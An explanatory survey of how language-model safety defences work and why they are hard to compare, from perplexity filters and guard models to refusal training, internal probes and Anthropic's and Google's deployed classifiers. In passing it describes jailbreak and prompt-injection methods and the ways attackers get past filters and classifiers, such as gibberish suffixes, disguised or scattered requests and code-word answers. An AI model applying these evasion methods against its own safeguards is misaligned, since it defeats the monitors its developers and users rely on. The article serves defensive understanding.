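# How safety defences for language models are classified, and why they are hard to compare

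## What is a safety defence for a language model, and how is it scored?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and generates text in reply. It learns to do this from a very large amount of writing, and some of what it learns could help a person do harm. Developers therefore train most models further to refuse certain requests. They disagree about borderline cases, but the main categories of requests to refuse are fairly stable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses eleven categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy and sexual content.

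A safety defence is any measure meant to stop a language model from producing harmful output or obeying hostile instructions. Examples include refusal training, a filter that scans what users type, and a second model that checks each answer before the user sees it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give harmful output that it would normally refuse. Someone who asks outright for a phishing email will probably get a refusal, but may get the email by putting the same request in a story, or in a cipher or language that the safety training barely covered.

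Maple and colleagues tested how much a request's presentation matters by giving eight openly available models 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests. Those three may be robust, but they may also have failed to interpret the rewritten requests, or reacted to signs of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful content.

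Prompt injection differs in that the hostile instructions sit inside material a model reads while working for someone else. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to an outside address. The attacker is whoever sent the message, not the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to the way developers build such applications. They combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the reply as if the model had kept the two apart, although current models enforce no boundary between them.

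People often conflate jailbreaks and prompt injections, as Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* notes, and both can lead to the same harms. The guide defines a jailbreak as getting around the model's safety mechanisms and a prompt injection as getting around the developer's instructions. One input can do both. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a "systematization of knowledge" (survey) paper by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. By that rule, the line about forwarding contacts is both, provided the assistant has a policy against leaking private data. A line that made the assistant write its summary in verse would be only an injection.

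### Why developers add defences to the model's own training

Refusal training works well on undisguised harmful requests. Mia and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with no added defence. It gave harmful help on 2.51% of the plainly worded harmful prompts in a test set called XSTest. Under nine jailbreak attacks, applied to 50 requests from another set called AdvBench, the rate averaged 34% and reached 76% for the most effective attack. The attacks may not account for the whole gap, because the two sets differ. But the two weakest attacks scored 0% and 2% on the AdvBench requests, which suggests that the model was not especially likely to help with those requests without an attack.

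Checks around a model also have a practical advantage, because a company that builds a product on a rented model can add them but cannot retrain the model. Retraining requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour. It also takes computing power, expertise and carefully chosen data, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that it must be repeated for each model.

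### The route of a request through a deployed system

Take a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot, and a user who types in a request for a phishing email. Between the typing and the reply, a defence can act at five points:

1. The text first reaches an input check. This may be a list of forbidden patterns, or a small classifier that developers have trained to spot harmful requests. If the check blocks the text, the user gets a stock refusal and the model never runs.
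2. If the text passes, the system joins it to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot's developer places ahead of the user's words. These can remind the model to refuse harmful requests however a user frames them.
3. The model processes the combined text. The refusal training takes effect here, although the developers did that work long before the request arrived.
4. As the model generates its answer piece by piece, a further defence can watch the model's internal state, or tilt the choice of the next word towards a refusal.
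5. The draft goes to an output check, which can release it, rewrite it or replace it with a refusal.

Xu and colleagues sort defences by these same points and name them pre-filter, system prompt, fine-tuning, intra-process and post-filter. A real system may use all five or only one. The output check is limited when the model can also take actions, such as sending messages or running code. The action may already have happened by the time the check reads the answer, and Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* that the check cannot undo it.

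A guardrail is a defence outside the model's weights that monitors or controls the model's inputs and outputs. The input check and the output check are simple examples. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model still produces the harmful content. For the phishing email, the request has to look harmless enough to pass the input check but be clear enough for the model to write the email.

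### The basic test

To test a defence, researchers need a list of harmful requests, an attack that rewrites them, a target model (the language model that the defence protects and the evaluation attacks) and a judge. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Xu and colleagues write the procedure down in three steps. The attack $T$ turns a harmful request $P_{harm}$ into a jailbreak prompt, the model $M$ answers it, and the judge says true or false:

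$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M(P_j), \qquad \text{Judge}(R, P_{harm}) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

The judge compares the answer $R$ with the original request and is not given the rewritten one, because an attack may disguise a request so heavily that the new wording no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of "true" verdicts, which some studies count over attempts and others over requests. Suppose the list has 100 requests and, without the defence, the attack obtains harmful output for 40 of them, so the ASR is 40%. With the defence on, the same attack succeeds for 10 requests, so the ASR is 10%. Hong and colleagues define the defence gain as the ASR without the defence minus the ASR with it, which here is 30 percentage points. Since 30 of the 40 successes have gone, a paper could also report the same result as a 75% reduction, which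 sounds much larger.

The gain depends on which prompts a defence stops as well as how many. If an input check blocks 60 of the 100 attack prompts, but the model would have refused those same 60 anyway, the ASR stays at 40% and the gain is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the share of jailbreak attempts that get past the guardrail, regardless of how the model responds.

Real tests are sometimes much smaller than this example. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses Across Seven Large Language Models* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested a safety reminder in the system prompt of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The reminder cut the ASR from 50% to 10%. The test used only 20 attack prompts, of which 10 succeeded before the change and 2 after, so a single changed verdict moves the ASR by five points. Niloy and Rahaman call the figures provisional because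 their judge for this part was a simple rule, with known faults, that looked for stock refusal phrases.

A test also has to specify what access the attacker has. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts, read the replies and adjust the prompts. With white-box access, the attacker can also use the model's weights and internal states to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards complying. Xu and colleagues apply the same distinction to defenders. Those with black-box access can filter or alter inputs and outputs, and those with white-box access can also retrain the model or monitor its internals. The attacker and defender may have different access. If the shop's chatbot runs on an open model rented from a hosting company, the shop has black-box access, but an attacker can download the weights and study them. A low ASR against black-box attackers is weak evidence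 about what an attacker with the weights could do.

### What the success rate leaves out

These figures all concern harmful requests, which most users never make. A false positive is a harmless request that the defence blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. When a harmless request is refused, whether by a filter or by the model, researchers call it over-refusal. Both are aspects of utility, which is how well the defended model still does ordinary, harmless tasks. A defence can lower utility without refusing anything, for instance by garbling a question so that the model answers it badly. It can also make each answer slower or more expensive. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) therefore measures lost accuracy on tasks, over-refusal, and the extra text that the model has to process.

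A fair test of over-refusal should use harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a crude filter that reacts to the topic alone will block both. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), an early shared test for jailbreaks and defences, pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan to run a fake charity, and the harmless one is a question about businesses that have misused donations in the past.

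Adding 100 harmless requests to the earlier example, with invented figures, gives this:

| | Harmful requests that succeed, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40 | 3 |
| With the defence | 10 | 12 |
| A model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

The model in the bottom row scores best on attack success rate (ASR) alone, because it refuses everything and no attack can succeed against it. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe," but nobody has a use for such a model.

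Two of the sixteen defences that Mia and colleagues tested, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, came close to the bottom row. In the study's set-up, both brought the ASR on XSTest's harmful prompts to 0%, but they also rejected all 250 of its harmless prompts, for a utility score of zero. Each therefore handled 44.44% of all the prompts correctly, which is the share of harmful prompts in the set. Llama-3.1-8B with no added defence handled 94.43% correctly. Despite its blanket refusal of harmless prompts, Robust Aligned still let through 6.67% on average under the nine jailbreak attacks.

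A benchmark can flag extreme cases, as Chao and colleagues do for any defence that refuses more than 90% of their harmless requests. Below that threshold, ranking two defences means deciding how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harm, and no formula settles this. For example, a rival to the defence in the table might let only 5 attacks through but refuse 20 harmless requests. The rival may be the better choice for a system that could give away instructions for a weapon, but the worse one for a homework helper.

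That decision would be possible if the figures were comparable. Mia and colleagues catalogue 63 distinct defences. Suppose the paper on one reports a fall in ASR from 90% to 10%, and the paper on another reports a fall from 40% to 5%. The first defence has the larger gain and the second has the lower final rate, but if the two teams used different target models, attacks, requests and judges, we can't tell from these figures which defence would do better under the same conditions. Hong and colleagues argue that an ASR or a defence gain is a property of the full configuration behind the result, not of the method, and that two results are directly comparable only when both the components and their relevant settings match.

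The choice of judge alone can drastically change the measured attack success rate (ASR). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages, and got an average ASR of 96.0% with a check for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model as judge. Agreeing on one judge would not fully solve this, because a judge may make more mistakes on some models or attacks than on others, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. Chao and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that researchers computed success rates in incomparable ways. Many more defences have appeared since, most with reported success, but nobody can tell from the published figures which is best.

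## How do the main kinds of defence work?

Most of the ideas behind current defences date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers tried them on small open models that are now old. Newer systems reuse and combine these ideas.

### Filters on the prompt

Someone who asks the shop's chatbot for a phishing email might first meet a perplexity filter, which blocks text that does not look like normal writing. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. Perplexity combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a prompt $X$ into one number:

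$$\text{ppl}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})\right)$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of one in ten, and it is far higher for gibberish.

The GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) attack uses a model's weights to compute a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and adds the string to a harmful request. The string is usually gibberish, so it tends to raise the prompt's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set a threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without an added string, and blocked every prompt above it. On five small open models,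 at most 1% of the GCG prompts got through.

A perplexity filter can miss a short burst of gibberish in a long prompt, because the ordinary text lowers the perplexity of the whole. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens each have a probability of one in ten, and 20 gibberish tokens each have a probability of one in ten thousand. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40. Jain and colleagues therefore also measured each run of ten tokens separately. This version flagged about 9% of ordinary harmless instructions, compared with 6% for the simple filter. They considered it untenable to drop so many, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

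Readable attacks pass the filter because perplexity measures how likely the wording is, not what it asks for. A phishing request inside a well-written story has low perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in Google's tests on its Gemini models, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. Filters can no longer reliably catch gibberish either. Jain and colleagues found that GCG could not keep perplexity low and still work, but the adapted attacks in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) had lower perplexity than natural prompts.

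A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, so it can react to meaning. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe the one from Meta that many later guards follow. They took the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and answers that Meta's staff had labelled. To check a message, the system gives Llama Guard a prompt with four parts:

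1. a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a description of what each one covers
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
3. the conversation
4. the required format of the verdict

Llama Guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories. Developers can also use the probability of that first word as a score and choose how strict to be. User messages and assistant replies need separate checks because a reply can be unsafe even when the question is not. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

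Because the categories are part of the prompt, a shop can replace them with its own. Inan and colleagues trained their model for this by sometimes deleting the violated categories from the list and changing the correct verdict to "safe", which taught it to apply only the categories in the prompt. Later guards extend the idea. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own guard with PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, both trained to detect violations of custom policies, and with AgentDoG, which examines the whole record of an agent's actions.

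A guard model fails when the target model can interpret a disguised request and the guard cannot. Guards are often smaller than the models they protect because running a second large model on every message is expensive, and their smaller size makes this failure more likely.

### Changing the prompt

Instead of blocking a suspicious prompt, a system can change it and hope that the attack breaks. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target. A paraphrase keeps the request but usually drops a gibberish suffix. The results depended on how the target treated the plain request:

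| Target model | ASR with GCG | ASR with GCG and paraphrasing | ASR of the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing prompts mostly returned the models to their normal behaviour, which for Alpaca meant complying with harmful requests. The method therefore needs a model with decent refusal training and an attack that depends on exact wording, since a persuasive story can remain persuasive when paraphrased. Paraphrasing also reduced quality on ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%. ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna responded to that answer by thanking the user for the information.

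Back-translation avoids the attacker's wording by starting from the model's answer, so it can act only after the target has written a first draft. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use these steps:

1. The target answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal.
2. If it complies, a second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it.
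3. The target receives the guessed request as a new prompt.
4. If the target refuses this time, the system withholds the first answer. Otherwise the user receives it unchanged.

If a jailbreak has produced a phishing email, the guess will be something like "write a phishing email", which the target is likely to refuse. The second model sometimes guesses badly, and a bad guess could block a harmless answer. The system therefore checks how probable the answer is given the guess, and if the probability is too low, it returns the answer without step 3.

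PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. On Vicuna-13B, back-translation cut the ASR of PAIR prompts from 92% to 6%, but the ASR was 44% when PAIR could see the defended system's replies as it worked. The scoring also favoured defences, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10. Some papers, including *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025), use "back-translation" for a different method, a form of paraphrasing that translates a prompt into another language, such as German, and back into English.

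SmoothLLM relies on how fragile computed suffixes are. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could bring its ASR below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each. The target answers every copy, and a checking function labels each answer as jailbroken or not. The user receives a randomly chosen answer from the majority group.

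Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the defence holds is then the chance that at least half the copies fail:

$$\Pr(\text{defence holds}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defence has about a 94% chance of holding, compared with 80% for one copy. But voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely. If the attack is a readable story that still works despite most typing errors, $\alpha$ might be only 0.3, and using five copies lowers the defence's chance of holding from 30% to 16%. Robey and colleagues derive $\alpha$ by assuming that an attack always fails once a fixed number of suffix characters have changed, which suits gibberish much better than stories. When Wang, Bai and colleagues let PAIR adapt to SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B, PAIR's ASR was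 98%, compared with 92% with no defence.

The method also takes roughly $N$ times as much computation per answer, and its random typing errors damage harmless prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the voting but replaces the typing errors with changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Adding safety instructions

A developer can also leave the user's text unchanged and put a safety reminder in the system prompt. This requires almost no resources and works with any model. However, the reminder is just more input alongside the attacker's text, so the model may not follow it, and Hong and colleagues report that its effectiveness depends heavily on exact wording. Wong and colleagues vary the reminder with the risk. Their system compares each prompt with known unsafe prompts, then selects a system prompt from options ranging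 from mild guidance to strict refusal.

Because the wording of a defensive prompt matters so much, developers can use a computer to search for it. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), from 2024, adapts the search method behind the GCG attack for defence. The search starts with an arbitrary string of tokens at the end of a jailbreak prompt and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a safe answer more probable. The program keeps switching to whichever jailbreak works best at that point, so that the string does not become specialised against a weak one. The developer then attaches the finished string to every prompt. The search needs white-box access to some model, but using the string does not. The string's protection is least certain against attacks unlike those in the search.

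### Training the model

If the request gets through these layers, the model's training has to stop it. In the simplest form of refusal training, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make those refusals more probable. Wong and colleagues note that overly cautious training data leads to over-refusal, while permissive data weakens safety.

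Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, which should be the refusal if the request is for help with phishing. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

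RLHF is expensive, and many developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, set out how it applies to safety. Each training example has a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_c$ such as a refusal, and a rejected answer $y_r$ with the harmful content. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_c) - \log r(y_r)]\big)\Big]$$

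where $r(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$ to the request, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The ratio $r(y_c)$ grows when the refusal becomes more probable than it was in the reference model, and $r(y_r)$ does the same for the harmful answer. The loss falls as the gap between them widens.

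Training adds little overhead to each later request, but it may not protect against disguises that the training examples did not cover. It can also leave refusal dependent on a small part of the network. Earlier work found that a few thousand neurons (single units of the network) play a central role in refusals, so someone who holds the weights can disable refusal while barely affecting other abilities. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko find those neurons and gradually switch them off during further preference training, so that other parts of the network have to learn to refuse. On four open models, this made such tampering much less effective and improved resistance to ordinary jailbreak prompts, with reductions in ASR of up to about 90% for some attacks. They did not consider attackers who retrain the model.

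Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. At each step, a program creates new attacks against the current model, and the model learns to refuse them. The method works well for image classifiers, where making an attack takes only one to five calculations. For language models in 2023, a single GCG string could take hours on several graphics processors. Jain and colleagues tried a substitute that needed less computation, mixing harmful prompts written by people into 20% of the training of a small Llama model. The ASR under GCG stayed at 96%. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began answering most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". Latent adversarial training, from 2024, reduces the computation needed by disturbing the model's internal states instead of searching for attack text.

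Unlearning targets a model's harmful answers directly. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing attacks and defences, classifies it separately from training on safe examples and from reinforcement learning. The toolkit includes one such method, Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely and safe ones more likely while preserving its performance on ordinary tasks. The idea is that different disguises for the same harmful request lead to similar answers, so making those answers less likely should help against all of the disguises. But much of the knowledge behind harmful answers also has harmless uses, and training may suppress the answers without removing that knowledge.

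Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also target the harmful answer, but they act inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or internal representation. Harmful text tends to produce recognisable patterns in these numbers. Developers train the model on both harmful and harmless text, comparing its hidden states with those of a frozen copy of the original model. Training pushes the hidden states for harmful text away from their original directions and keeps those for harmless text close to the original. If a jailbreak later gets the model to start a harmful answer, the altered states should disrupt it, often producing nonsense rather than a refusal. The method can work without recognising the attack, but only if the harmful text used in training is similar enough to what the attacker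 wants.

Newer models can also reason about safety rules before they answer. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from late 2024, developers give a model the written safety policy and collect examples of it reasoning from the relevant rules to an answer. They then train the model on the good examples with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this behaviour. Such a model can work out that a story is really a request for a phishing email, while a model that answers immediately may go along with it. But the reasoning takes extra time and can reach the wrong conclusion. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also found that safety training based on reasoning left refusal just as dependent on a few neurons as before.

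### Steering and monitoring the model as it writes

A model writes one token at a time, and an answer that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to help, while one that begins with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse. Safety-aware decoding changes the probabilities of these first tokens. In SafeDecoding, from 2024, developers train a second version of the model to refuse more readily. For the first few tokens of each answer, the system compares the two versions and shifts the original's probabilities towards those of the cautious one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original gives "Sure" 70% and "Sorry" 10%, while the cautious version gives them 5% and 90%. Shifting the original's probabilities halfway is enough to make "Sorry" more likely, at 50% against 37.5%. The original then continues alone, which limits the extra computation but gives no protection if an answer starts innocently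 and becomes harmful later.

Activation steering makes a similar change to the hidden states. Wong and colleagues describe versions in which developers compare hidden states from safe and unsafe prompts and compute the direction that separates them. If the model drifts towards harmful output, the system adds a multiple of that direction to push the model back towards refusal. Adding too much could make the model refuse harmless requests as well.

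The same hidden states can serve as an alarm. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability of harm:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

Developers learn the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. The probe adds almost no computation because the target model already computes its hidden states. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, and each model needs its own.

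Training a probe to raise the alarm partway through an answer takes care, because the labels describe whole conversations. Two conversations may share a harmless opening and differ only at the end. If one is labelled harmful and the other harmless, ordinary training would push the probe's harm score towards 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so a harmless opening to a harmful conversation counts for little. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token doesn't trigger the alarm.

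Probes trained on short prompts also did badly on long ones in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe that averages its scores over the whole text can miss one harmful paragraph in a long document, much as a perplexity filter can miss a short suffix. Training on long prompts would have raised costs more than tenfold, so the researchers changed the probe to use the highest score anywhere in the text. This improved results on long prompts, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the probe.

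Some detectors use gradients, which describe how each weight would have to change to make a particular answer more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients for certain weights, so the detector compares a new prompt's gradients with that pattern, without changing the model. Computing gradients requires an extra pass through the network, so these detectors need more computation than probes.

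### Checking and rewriting the answer

A moderation classifier reads the model's answer. Guards such as Llama Guard can check either prompts or answers, depending on their instructions. Checking answers has an advantage because a useful phishing email is usually recognisable as one, however strange the prompt was. But users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the developer has to choose when to check. *SentGuard* (2026) describes the trade-off. A guard that waits for the complete answer has all the context but cannot stop the answer midway. Checking every token lets the guard stop an answer soonest, but it requires many more checks, often of incomplete text.

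SentGuard checks the answer at the end of each sentence. The target writes the next sentence while the guard checks the last one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, checks the prompt first and then labels each token of the answer safe, unsafe or controversial as it appears. *ADTGuard* (2026) reads the target's hidden states across several layers and over time instead of using a separate guard model. On four of five test sets, it detected harmful answers in progress better than the separate guards it was compared with.

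Checks on the model's answer work less well when the attacker has told the model to write in a secret code, because the text may look harmless without the prompt.

In self-evaluation, the target model reads the request and its own draft response, then judges whether the draft is harmful. This requires no extra model or training, but the target has to be good at judging. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the method against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts. Self-evaluation cut the attack success rate from 36% to 4% on a version of GPT-3.5, but only from 96% to 88% on Vicuna-13B.

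Aligner, from 2024, edits the target's answer, whereas the methods described so far can only release or withhold it. It is a small model trained on questions with original and improved answers, so that it learned to turn the first into the second. Given the user's question and the target's draft, it writes a corrected draft, which might keep general advice about email security and drop the phishing text. It needs no access to the target's weights, so one Aligner can serve many models. However, the user has to wait while Aligner writes its version, and it may miss a harm or spoil a good answer.

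### What the large laboratories deploy

The best-documented deployed system is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. A user with one could get help with every step of making a weapon. The developers began with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, it allows explaining school-level chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote thousands of example requests and answers based on this list. Other programs translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreaks. The developers trained two classifiers on these examples and a pool of harmless text. One checks the prompt. The other estimates at every token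 how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

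Further testing revealed two ways round the pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in metaphors and code words that looked innocent on their own. Such attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers would find versions that reduced accuracy less, so they built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one saw only about 10% of the traffic. In the final design, a probe replaces the smaller classifier. It monitors every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system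 combines the two scores.

The table shows their results for each design. An attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
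| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security from the third design to the final one is much less certain. Testers found one serious attack on the final design in 198,000 attempts, and at the third design's rate they would have found one or two. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed over the course of testing. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own measurements the first design refused only 0.073%, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one. Nobody in the final test found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the reward programme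 had found some for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage design. Unlike in Anthropic's design, the probe decides alone both when its score is very low and when it is very high, and only uncertain prompts go to a language model. The combination sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. The study covered only prompts, not answers.

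According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for biological risks. A fast classifier determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that are. A topic is probably harder to disguise than an intention, but filtering by topic also sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second stage. Outside the laboratories, *PGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a lightweight check on every token and a slower guard that reasons about whatever the check flags.

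## How do surveys classify the defences, and why do their classes disagree?

One survey classifies SmoothLLM as an output check, and another classifies it as a change to the prompt. SmoothLLM garbles several copies of a prompt and then takes a vote over the model's answers, so each class fits one part of the method. Many disagreements between surveys arise because they classify a method by different parts of it, even though they agree on how it works.

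### Schemes based on when a defence acts

An early classification, common around 2024, separates prompt-level defences from model-level ones. Prompt-level defences work on the text that enters the model, for example by filtering or paraphrasing it. Model-level defences work through the model itself, for example by retraining it or monitoring its internal states. A check on the finished answer has no natural place in this classification, because it changes neither the prompt nor the model.

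Many newer schemes sort by time instead. For their toolkit *AISafetyLab*, Zhang and colleagues first ask whether a defence belongs to training or to inference, the period when the finished model is answering requests. They then divide each half into three. Xu and colleagues use five deployment stages, and Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, use six. The three schemes line up roughly as follows:

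| Point in the process | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model is in use | Safety data tuning; reinforcement learning; unlearning | Fine-tuning | Training |
| Before the model reads the prompt | Input modification | Pre-filter; system prompt | Input guard; input modification |
| While the model works | Decoding guidance | Intra-process | Inference |
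| After the model has answered | Output monitoring | Post-filter | Output refinement; output guard |

The rows match better across surveys than the classes within them. Xu and colleagues give the system prompt a class of its own, while Luo and Han put safety reminders under input modification, together with SmoothLLM. Zhang and colleagues use "input modification" for every defence that acts before the model runs, including filters that block a prompt without modifying it.

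Luo and Han separate blocking from modifying, a distinction that matters in their experiment because it combines defences. Two guards can inspect the same prompt and either can reject it, but two modifications must run in sequence, so the second works on text the first has already changed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers a longer stretch of a system's life. Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*, summarise the scheme from NIST's March 2025 report on adversarial machine learning and then extend it. It has five main classes:

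- **Training-time interventions** make the model itself harder to misuse.
- **Deployment-time interventions** surround the model with filters, instructions and similar measures once it is part of a product.
- **Evaluation-time interventions** are tests that look for weaknesses and help developers choose safeguards.
- **Indirect mitigations** limit the damage on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce harmful output. Watermarks, which let people trace a text to the model that wrote it, are one example.
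- **Mitigations against indirect prompt injection** deal with hostile instructions in outside material, for instance by keeping trusted and untrusted data apart.

NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for attacks that the user types, and counts jailbreaks among them. This is why a review of defences against prompt injection also covers refusal training and other measures against jailbreaks.

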